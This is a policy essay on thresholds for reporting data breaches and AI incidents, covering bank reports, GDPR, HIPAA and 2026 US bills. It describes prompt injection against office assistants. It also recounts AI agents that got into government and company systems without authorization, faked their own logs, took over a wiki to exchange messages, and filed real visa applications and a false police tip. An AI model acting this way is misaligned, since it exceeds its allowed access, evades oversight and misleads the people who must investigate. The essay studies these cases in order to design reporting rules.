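Fines for missed cases can give a bank a strong incentive to report transactions that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose a report costs the bank $500, failing to report a criminal transaction brings a $1 million fine, and the authorities catch every omission. The bank then saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the cutoff falls to one in 20,000. The bank has no reason to count the time investigators spend on the harmless reports.

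US filings of suspicious activity reports grew about 39%, from 1,659,123 in 2014 to 2,301,163 in 2019, according to Treasury financial crime agency figures in Aperio Intelligence's *The FinCEN Files* (2020). The agency had published no figures on how many of these reports law enforcement used. Staff at such agencies have repeatedly warned that defensive reporting dilutes the intelligence they receive. Banks blame regulators for saying too little about what they want and for pressing banks to show compliance.

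The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, has criticized the suspicious activity reporting system for years. Hardy's *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations* describes one of its studies and gives the main finding in the title. According to RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, the focus on filing more reports has not produced better outcomes.

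*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (2025) examines this question across the European Union, using data from Europol, the World Bank and other public sources. According to RUSI's summary of an analysis of the relationship between reports and convictions, each additional report contributed less to convictions as the volume grew. This is weaker than Takáts's claim, because later reports can help less than earlier ones without making the authorities worse off.

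Defensive filing also varies with how regulators behave. In the Netherlands, where banks and authorities cooperated more than in the United States, the number of reports fell and their quality improved.

A bank reports its customers' conduct, but a company that suffers a data breach reports its own failure, which gives it a reason to stay silent that a bank usually lacks. HIPAA's penalties are also too rare to frighten many companies into filing. A new AI law with large fines and confidential reports would come closer to the conditions in Takáts's model.

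### The EU's plan to raise the GDPR threshold

The EU is considering a move in the opposite direction from HIPAA's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies report a breach to their data protection authority only if it is likely to result in a high risk to people, and that they have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show what fewer breach reports would save.

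The proposal raises the level of risk that triggers a report and reverses the default for cases where the risk is unclear. Today, a company that cannot tell how serious a breach is must report it, because it cannot show that a risk is unlikely. Under the new wording, the company could argue that it need not report because it has not found that a high risk is likely. The insurer, with a 30% chance that its files left its systems, might make that argument, although the files' medical contents would weaken its case.

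The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gives its reasons in a draft of its position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (June 2026). The draft aims to reduce the burden on companies while ensuring that authorities still have the information they need. The threshold for reporting a breach to authorities would be the same as for notifying the people affected. Companies would still have to assess the risk of each breach and document it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy authorities, would publish lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk. Those lists could settle many unresolved cases, for instance by covering any unauthorized access to medical files.

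The authorities that would lose these reports support the change. In February, EDPB and EDPS (2026) endorsed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. They expected the change to make the burden on organizations much lighter and, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Digital Omnibus Part 2*, to have no substantial effect on people's protection. But they opposed letting the Commission revise the EDPB's reporting template and risk list, according to Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws*. Osborne Clarke notes that a company could still have only 24 hours to report the same incident under EU cybersecurity law.

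This support is good evidence that many reports of low-risk breaches are of little use to the people who read them. It is weaker evidence that the new threshold would miss few harmful breaches, because authorities would have to rely on companies to recognize a high risk, and a company can be confident and wrong, as Sentara was about 569 patients.

EU ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on October 21, 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The position keeps the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Companies would report through national entry points instead of the single EU portal that the Commission wanted (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though Rudl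 (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, links Germany's objections to other parts of the package, such as the cookie rules. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so the current threshold will remain in force for some time.

### Separate thresholds for regulators and the public

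Many of the costs of needless reports come from telling the public. Suppose a needless confidential report costs the company and the regulator $5,000 between them, while a needless public notice costs $100,000. With the model's ratio of 19, presuming harm is worthwhile for confidential reports if a missed incident costs more than $95,000, and for public notices if it costs more than $1.9 million. A law can therefore sensibly presume harm for confidential reports but require signs of harm before a company has to notify the public.

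The GDPR already sets a lower threshold for reporting a data breach to regulators than for notifying the people affected. The EU's proposal would apply the higher threshold to both, so companies would file fewer of the cheaper reports to regulators but would still have to send the same expensive notices to the people affected.

The Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents reflects the same concern about volume. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that an infringement of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it interfered significantly with those rights on a large scale, a threshold meant to prevent too many reports. Suppose a hiring system rejects three qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. The provider might not have to report it until the system had rejected many more. The threshold therefore deprives authorities of early warnings, but it doesn't spare the public unnecessary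 letters, because these reports go only to authorities.

Separate thresholds do not help the people affected by an unresolved incident unless the regulator follows up. In the model, the regulator would receive all 430 reports, while the public would at first hear about only the 30 proven cases. If the regulator examined all 400 unresolved incidents and settled half of them, it could order notices for 10 more harmful incidents and close 190 harmless ones without notices. If it had staff to examine only 20, chosen at random, it would find one harmful incident on average, even if it settled every case. If it investigated as small a share of incidents as OCR does of small breaches, it would find hardly any.

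Confidential reports may also increase defensive filing, because companies lose so little by filing them. Large fines for failing to report would add to the problem, as they do for banks. A regulator can limit defensive filing by saying clearly what it wants reported, accepting minor incidents in periodic batches, and telling companies which reports were useful. But it still needs enough staff to find the 20 harmful incidents among the 400.

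## Proving that an AI incident exposed no data

A presumption produces fewer needless reports when investigators can settle more incidents, and their ability to settle AI incidents depends heavily on which records a company keeps. The health insurer recorded its assistant opening 2,000 files but kept no record of the messages the assistant sent.

### Reachable, retrieved, sent out, used

Data is reachable if an attacker or a straying AI agent could access it. The AI system retrieves the data when it opens or copies it, and sends it out when the data reaches someone outside the organization. Someone may then use the data, for example to commit fraud. A company that can rule out one stage has usually ruled out the later ones too, so it should look for a rebuttal at the earliest stage it can.

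| Stage | Records that bear on it | What would help rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Permission settings; the data holder's inventory of what each system stores | The assistant's account had no right to open the files |
| Retrieved | Tool calls; the data holder's own access logs | Complete logs contain no request for the files |
| Sent out | Network traffic; the assistant's messages and other outputs | Complete outgoing records contain no customer data, or a filter blocked every message |
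| Used | Fraud complaints; criminal forums; sign-in records for stolen passwords | Seldom anything conclusive |

Investigators can search the prompt log, which contains everything the model read, for a hidden instruction and so distinguish a prompt injection from misuse by an employee. The log doesn't show whether the model obeyed the instruction, so they also need the tool calls, which are the model's requests to other programs, such as one that opens a file or sends an email.

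Network records alone may not prove that an incident exposed no data. An assistant can include a patient's diagnosis in an ordinary-looking reply, and software that searches outgoing traffic for copies of files would miss it. Investigators would have to read what the assistant wrote.

They should also avoid relying on logs that the AI system can edit, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own logs. It is safer to record what happened on the data holder's server, or with software outside the model's control.

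A log that shows no transfer is good evidence only if it would have recorded one. Suppose the insurer had kept a log that captures 95% of outgoing transfers, and it contained no sign of the files. The 30% chance that they left would fall to about 2% (0.3 × 0.05 ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7)). If the log captured only half of all transfers, the chance would still be about 18%. The insurer could plausibly call 2% a "low probability", but would have trouble justifying that description of 18%.

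Companies may not know how complete their logs are. In 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents and email, could summarize a file without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the problem but did not notify customers. A hospital that relied on that log to conclude that nobody had opened a file through Copilot might have been wrong through no fault of its own.

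### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI had asked it to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, as Gibson reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

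Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia, at about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 Canberra time (still June 18 in the United States).

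OpenAI did not notice the Medicare access at the time. After the Hugging Face incident it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the access by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

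In that email, OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, admits that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization. Unlike the email, its account of the Medicare portal, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. It still says that the model did not access individual patient or client records.

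The government also said that nobody's personal information had been accessed, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information the agent reached "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, states the position more cautiously, reporting no current evidence of access to personal information or of a wider compromise while investigations continue.

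Some researchers questioned whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that archived code from the portal directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, which could explain how the agent got in without a password. The same code could explain how the agent knew some internal file names, and the files it wrote might have been charts that the portal created for any visitor. But after Martin's article, OpenAI said on September 28 that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials, which a guest entrance does not explain.

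The best reason to think no patient's records leaked is that the portal was built to publish totals. If the server held no individual records and had no connection to systems that did, no one could have reached those records through it. But a password taken from one system may open another, so to rule out a leak, Services Australia would also need to know what each credential could open and check whether anyone had used it.

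OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The company conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

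OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the incident to send the email, and its account was still unreliable, because 18 days later it contradicted what the email said about credentials. A company that decided against reporting because of the email's findings would have relied on a mistake. An early report that the company had to correct as it learned more would have served Services Australia better, because the agency could have started checking its own systems in August.

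OpenAI found activity at three other Australian agencies, and the evidence differs at each.

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to browsers, and retrieved settings, logs and website metadata.
- At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to be accessible.
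- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. What they did download appeared to be public.

OpenAI said none of these agencies lost individual crime, patient or survey records. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company notified the Victorian department on September 10, the crime bureau on September 18 and the institute on September 24. OpenAI thought the institute's case did not meet the company's criterion for disclosure because the activity seemed consistent with public access, but only the institute could say with authority which of its data was public.

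### Who held the evidence

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia could have proved on its own that the Medicare incident was harmless. OpenAI had the records of the agent's run, including its task and the commands it gave. Services Australia knew what the server stored, what the credentials gave access to and what its own logs contained. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22.

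At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security as warning that if a leading AI lab could not see its own agent doing this in real time, other organizations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

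Outsiders had only partial evidence. Martin noted on September 25 that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to link the same groups of agents to attempted attacks in May and June on the Australian institute, a university library in New Mexico and the website Data USA. Such records can prove that somebody tried to get in, but they usually don't show what the website sent back.

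This split matters because data breach laws usually bind the organization that holds the data. If the agent had retrieved patients' records, Australia's scheme would have required Services Australia to assess the breach and notify patients if serious harm was likely. But Services Australia did not know about the incident for 12 weeks, and OpenAI, which knew by mid-August, was an intruder rather than the holder of the records. HIPAA would leave a similar gap because it covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, and a developer does not become a hospital's contractor when its agent breaks into the hospital's systems.

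A presumption that applies only to the data holder therefore has no effect until someone tells the holder about the intrusion. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires AI developers to report such breakouts. They describe another 2026 case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In a case like that, investigators might need records from the developer, the lab and all three victims.

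The law could divide the burden of proof according to who holds the evidence. A developer would have to tell the data holder about any unauthorized access and hand over the relevant records, whether or not it thought the access had caused harm. The holder would then assess whether patients' data was compromised. OpenAI did offer Services Australia supporting evidence. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) also quotes the company's promise of technical information to help the affected organizations investigate, but OpenAI chose when to make both offers.

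### Logs that companies delete for privacy

OpenAI could investigate the Medicare incident in August because it still had records from June. Its wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialized processors, and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents.

If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, those from June 18 would have been gone by July 18, three days before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That attack led OpenAI to look through old runs.

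Companies have good reasons to delete AI logs quickly. A prompt may contain a customer's medical history or an employee's complaint about a manager, and a log of a million prompts is worth stealing. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and many businesses ask AI suppliers not to store their prompts. But a company that deletes its logs may also delete the only proof that an incident exposed no data.

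In May 2025, a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. Its duty to preserve new logs ended that September. A court or regulator can order records preserved in this way only after someone knows there is a dispute, and by then the records of an unnoticed incident may already have been deleted.

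Retention periods should therefore reflect how long incidents take to find. The health insurer discovered the malicious email after three weeks. With a 14-day limit, every record of the assistant's actions would have been deleted by then, and with a 30-day limit the security team would have had nine days to copy them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would have been long enough for both the insurer's case and OpenAI's review in August.

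A company can also keep less sensitive records for longer than the prompts. The insurer could delete its prompts after 30 days but keep a list of which files the assistant opened and when, where it sent messages, and how large those messages were. If the assistant opened 400 megabytes of files and sent out only two kilobytes that day, the insurer could rule out a transfer of all the files, but not a short message containing one customer's diagnosis. The list would therefore reduce the number of possible victims without always showing whether any data was exposed.

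A presumption rule makes a company bear the risk of missing logs. That is less fair if a privacy regulator demanded that the company delete them. Legislators who want a presumption should therefore say how long companies may keep these logs and protect the logs from other uses, such as monitoring staff.

### A flaw without victims and a theft with many

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might read the email and send company data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim had told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim announced it. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

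EchoLeak made data reachable, but nobody has shown that an attacker retrieved any. EchoLeak alone would not trigger HIPAA's presumption of a breach for a hospital that used Copilot, because a security weakness is not by itself an impermissible use or disclosure. This limit is sensible, because if every customer had to presume a breach whenever a supplier fixed a serious flaw, patients would receive letters about attacks that probably never happened. A regulator might still want Microsoft to report the flaw and identify the records that supported the statement that customers were unaffected. Most customers had no practical way to check that statement themselves.

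The Salesloft Drift theft in August 2025 left less doubt about whether data was exposed. Drift was an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites and connected to Salesforce, where many of them store customer records and support requests. Thieves stole the digital keys to those connections and used them to export data from hundreds of companies over about ten days. They did not need to trick the AI model, because the chat tool had standing access to the data.

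Google's security researchers investigated the theft and found that the thieves had deleted records of some of their export jobs but left the underlying logs intact. Victims could therefore still establish what the thieves had searched for and taken. Since those companies could prove that data had left, a presumption either way would have made little difference to them.

The investigations were also unusually useful for assessing the last stage, use of the stolen data. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data, replaced them all, and reported no suspicious activity connected with them. It could look for misuse because the tokens opened its own systems. A hospital has no comparable way to learn whether someone has used a patient's diagnosis, and it can't replace the diagnosis.

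### Patient data in a chatbot

The problem is different when employees paste patient data into a chatbot, because the organization may know exactly what data left and where it went. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said it had received several reports of employees giving personal data to chatbots. One employee had entered patients' medical data against the rules of the doctors' practice where they worked. In March 2025 a former contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with data on up to 3,000 people who had applied to a flood recovery program. The authority announced the breach that October.

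Suppose a doctor at a US clinic uses a personal account to paste one patient's referral letter into a public chatbot and asks for a shorter version. The letter contains the patient's name, birth date and HIV diagnosis. The disclosure is impermissible because HIPAA requires a contract with any company that handles patient data on a clinic's behalf, and the clinic has none with the chatbot's developer. The developer stores users' chats, so the clinic can't use the exception for recipients who could not have retained the information. The disclosure is therefore presumed to be a breach, and the clinic has to weigh HIPAA's four factors.

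1. **The information.** The letter identifies the patient and reveals a diagnosis that could cost him a job or a relationship. This factor counts heavily against the clinic.
2. **The recipient.** The developer has no HIPAA duty to this patient, unlike another hospital. But it is a known company with a published privacy policy and no obvious interest in him, so the risk is lower than with an anonymous thief.
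3. **Whether anyone acquired or viewed the information.** The developer's servers received and stored the letter, which looks like acquisition. The clinic doesn't know whether an employee read it during a safety review, or whether the developer will use it to train a model.
4. **What the clinic did to reduce the risk.** The doctor can delete the chat and turn off the use of chats for training. Proof would be harder to get, since a developer may not give a clinic written confirmation about an employee's personal account.

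On these facts, the clinic would probably have to notify the patient. It cannot show what happened to the letter, and given the diagnosis, a mistake could do serious harm. Under Australia's harm-first rule, a similar clinic might not have to notify its patient, because it could reasonably think that a chatbot company is unlikely to seriously harm him.

A few changes could reverse the result under HIPAA. Suppose the letter had no name or birth date, the doctor used the clinic's business account, and the developer confirmed in writing that it had deleted the chat, had not used it for training and had no record of anyone opening it. The clinic could then make a good case that the probability of compromise was low. If it also had the required contract with the developer and the doctor had a permitted reason to use the tool, there might be no impermissible disclosure.

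Fast deletion hurt the insurer, which needed its own record of what its assistant had done, but it helps the clinic by removing the recipient's copy. The clinic still needs to know what the doctor pasted, though. If she deletes the chat before telling anyone and can't remember which letters she shortened, the clinic may not be able to work out whom to notify. It should save its own copy of the chat before asking the developer to erase the rest.

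### From ransomware to prompt injection

HHS has applied the presumption to ransomware, which its rule did not mention. Ransomware encrypts an organization's files, and the attacker demands money for the key. In its July 2016 fact sheet on ransomware and HIPAA, HHS reasoned that attackers who encrypt data have taken "possession or control" of it and so have acquired it, which makes the encryption an impermissible disclosure. A hospital therefore cannot start by presuming that nobody read or took its patients' data just because the files never left its servers.

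The hospital can still rebut the presumption. HHS advised hospitals to identify the type of malicious software, work out what it was designed to do, and check whether it had communicated with the attacker or spread to other systems. It also told them to consider whether the attack had made patients' data unavailable or unreliable. If the hospital had properly encrypted the files before the attack and they were still protected when it happened, the data may not have been "unsecured" and the duty to notify may not apply.

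The insurer's one remaining argument is that the presumption never applied because the assistant had permission to open the files. HHS could use the same reasoning to answer that an outsider was controlling the assistant when it opened them, just as an outsider controls the software that encrypts a hospital's files.

The comparison with ransomware is weaker in other cases, because ransomware makes data unreadable to the hospital, while a hidden instruction may have no effect at all. If the assistant reads a malicious email and ignores the instructions in it, the attacker has gained control of nothing. The same is true of a flaw like EchoLeak before anyone exploits it. The presumption should apply only once the assistant retrieves protected data on an outsider's instructions. If a filter then blocks the data from leaving, the insurer can cite that to rebut the presumption.

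The Medicare incident does not fit the precedent well either, because no outside attacker was directing OpenAI's agent. If a similar agent retrieved patients' records from a hospital, HHS would not need the ransomware theory, because the agent's developer would be an outsider with unauthorized access to the records. The hospital would have to notify patients unless it could rebut the presumption, which would probably require the developer's logs.

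Rebuttal may also be harder for prompt injection than for ransomware. Analysts who recognize a strain of ransomware often know whether it copies files before encrypting them, but a language model can respond differently each time it reads the same email. Even if the insurer replayed the attack 100 times on a copy of its assistant and the copy never sent out a file, the true rate of sending files could be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test would also need the same model, settings and surrounding data, and the supplier may have changed the model since the attack. A replay can therefore support a rebuttal but can't substitute for a record of what the assistant did during the attack.

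The 2016 guidance also has a legal weakness. It calls encryption by an attacker a disclosure, but the Fifth Circuit later read "disclosure" more narrowly in the M.D. Anderson case. HHS would have a stronger legal position if it described a successful prompt injection as unauthorized access or use, both of which also appear in HIPAA's definition of a breach. It could do this in new guidance, as it did for ransomware, but a formal rule would be harder for a company to dispute.

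## Proposed AI reporting thresholds, tested on real incidents

In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI, members of Congress and the White House all called for AI companies to report some incidents that harmed nobody. Most of the proposals resemble listed-event rules. They differ on how to treat incidents that begin in tests, as the Hugging Face attack did.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, a month after announcing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI would count only behavior that "could bypass" another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information as serious incidents.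 California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition, and OpenAI's wording is one option.

Because of the word "could", the state would not have to prove that an agent took anything. It would still have to prove that the agent's conduct was capable of getting past the controls, and the developer would not have to disprove it. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A developer could argue that a failed attempt was never capable of succeeding, and the state would need technical evidence to rebut that.

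The wording is also narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had already disclosed, but probably not OpenAI's agents taking over a dormant wiki to exchange messages, because nobody has shown that the agents accessed confidential information there. The proposed duty to monitor may matter more than the definition, because developers can only report incidents they notice.

### Three bills in Congress

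In September, Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement for AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. Three House bills would require at least some reports to the government.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the first on July 23, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give large AI companies 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security after becoming aware that a system had

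- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down,
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism,
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or
- done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

Only the last item requires harm. The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day, but only after a hearing and a finding that the company had broken the law. The bill contains no presumption, so an inconclusive investigation would favor the company.

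None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example when they introduced the bill, although the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required a report. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the matter by requiring a developer that claims the exemption to prove that the system never acted outside the test environment.

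Moran also sponsored the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose draft dates from June. A developer that "knows, or reasonably believes" that a listed event has occurred would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department. The list includes signs that a model is trying to deceive its evaluators or get unauthorized access to systems, and some dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet used. The bill exempts such behavior in a test only if the test was designed to elicit it and nothing else did, the model is not in production, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. That exemption probably would not cover the Hugging Face attack.

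The same bill covers near misses that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, if the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing harm. Suppose a model gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, and the only reason no harm follows is that the person is a curious student. The developer would have to report this near miss, but the provision would not apply if a filter had blocked the answer. This limits the number of reports, but the developer has to work out why nothing happened, which may be as hard as working out whether harm occurred.

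Moran's bill would accept incomplete first reports and require updates. It would also stop anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer, though a plaintiff could still prove the case with independent evidence. Governments could not use the reported information to regulate or penalize the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a risk to the public. This protection should encourage candor, but regulators might have to argue over where they first learned a fact.

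The third bill, Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes closest to California's SB 53. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident in much the same way, but it counts the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model even if no one is injured. Developers would have 72 hours to report. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could say that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

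### Twenty visa applications

During a test, Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill out. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and another 19 in August.

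Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on October 8. A department official said the department had processed none of them and the model had not hacked or compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

Anthropic disclosed other incidents at the same time. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police in early October, and they criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company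 has since turned off some of its test models' access to the live web and added oversight.

The visa incident is unusual because there is such good evidence that it was harmless. Anthropic knew what the model had submitted, and the State Department knew what had happened to the applications. The incident caused no injury or catastrophe, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. It still showed that a model could move from a practice exercise to a live government website.

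An earlier report might have prevented the 19 applications in August, but Anthropic did not yet know about the one in May. Any deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until late September, so only better monitoring could have produced a warning in time.

### "Not optional"

The White House responded on October 9 through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and called this process "not optional".

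That demand is broader than any of the bills because it covers incidents that caused no harm and isn't limited to a list of events. It also doesn't define an incident, so a company deciding whether to report a model's failed login would have no test to apply and nothing to rebut. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face. The task force mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, but until the task force defines an incident and sets consequences, the demand works mainly through political pressure.

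The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Requiring immediate publication without legal protection gives companies a reason to write as little as possible.

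In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with definitions he could use. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident.

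The health insurer's incident probably would not count, because the agencies treat a prompt injection as an instruction, even though it comes from an attacker. Hoefer considers this a careful distinction, and it may help researchers separate attacks from models' own failures. But a company can apply it only if it knows why the agent acted. If the insurer had found the opened files but not the email, it could not have told whether anyone had instructed the assistant. Michael's process could address this by requiring a report whenever the cause is unknown.

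### Three illustrative clauses

The author wrote the following clauses as illustrations, and none comes from a bill. They apply to companies that operate AI systems as well as to developers. One reason to include operators, given in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), is that developers have trouble observing incidents once other people are running their openly available models.

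The presumption clause reads:

> If an AI system, or anyone using it or its credentials, opens, copies or discloses nonpublic data without permission or for someone who has no permission, each company responsible for the system or the data must report this to the regulator within 30 days of discovering it. A company does not have to report an incident if it can show a low probability of compromise, but every quarter it must send the regulator a list of the incidents it did not report, with its reasons.

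The clause applies once somebody or something has reached the data, so a security flaw alone does not trigger it. Because it covers acting for someone who lacks permission, the insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its assistant was allowed to open the files. The clause presumes compromise rather than harm because a company can find out where data went much more easily than what a stranger later did with it. The standard for rebutting that presumption is the one in HIPAA.

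Unlike HIPAA, the clause lets the regulator see at least a summary of every rebuttal and ask for the evidence behind any that look weak. A company has 30 days to establish the facts by examining logs and obtaining records from other companies, so the clause offers no legal protection for early reports. Reports go only to the regulator, which can order a company to warn the people affected.

The harm-first clause reads:

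> A company that suspects an AI incident must investigate it within 30 days. If a reasonable person with the company's evidence would conclude that the incident has seriously harmed a person or organization, or probably will, the company must tell the regulator and those at risk within 72 hours. Otherwise it must keep its written finding for five years and show it to the regulator on request.

Under this clause, a company must report an incident only if it finds harm. The clause contains no presumption of harm for the company to rebut, so an inconclusive investigation doesn't lead to a report. The threshold resembles Australia's, but it also covers harm to organizations, because AI agents may damage a company without hurting its customers. The duty to investigate makes it harder for a company to benefit from not knowing whether an incident caused harm.

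The regulator sees a decision not to report only if it asks for it. The people at risk get a notice because, by the time the duty applies, they have good reason to act on it. The clause does not protect the notice from use in court, because the incidents involved have probably hurt someone, and the victims may need the notice as evidence.

The listed-event clause reads:

> A company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning that an AI system it develops or operates has (a) acted on someone else's computer system outside its assigned task, (b) followed hidden instructions to open or send nonpublic data, or (c) evaded its operator's monitoring. This applies even if the event did no harm or began in a test. The company may correct its report, and may withdraw it if the event did not happen. Nobody may use the report itself as evidence of fault.

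This list covers only what AI systems do, because data breach laws already cover many thefts and mistakes by people. The clause does not presume harm, so a company cannot avoid reporting an incident by showing that it was harmless. Like a nuclear plant, a company that wants to withdraw a report has to convince a regulator that already knows about the incident. The clause also mentions tests, which avoids the gap in the Kill Switch Act.

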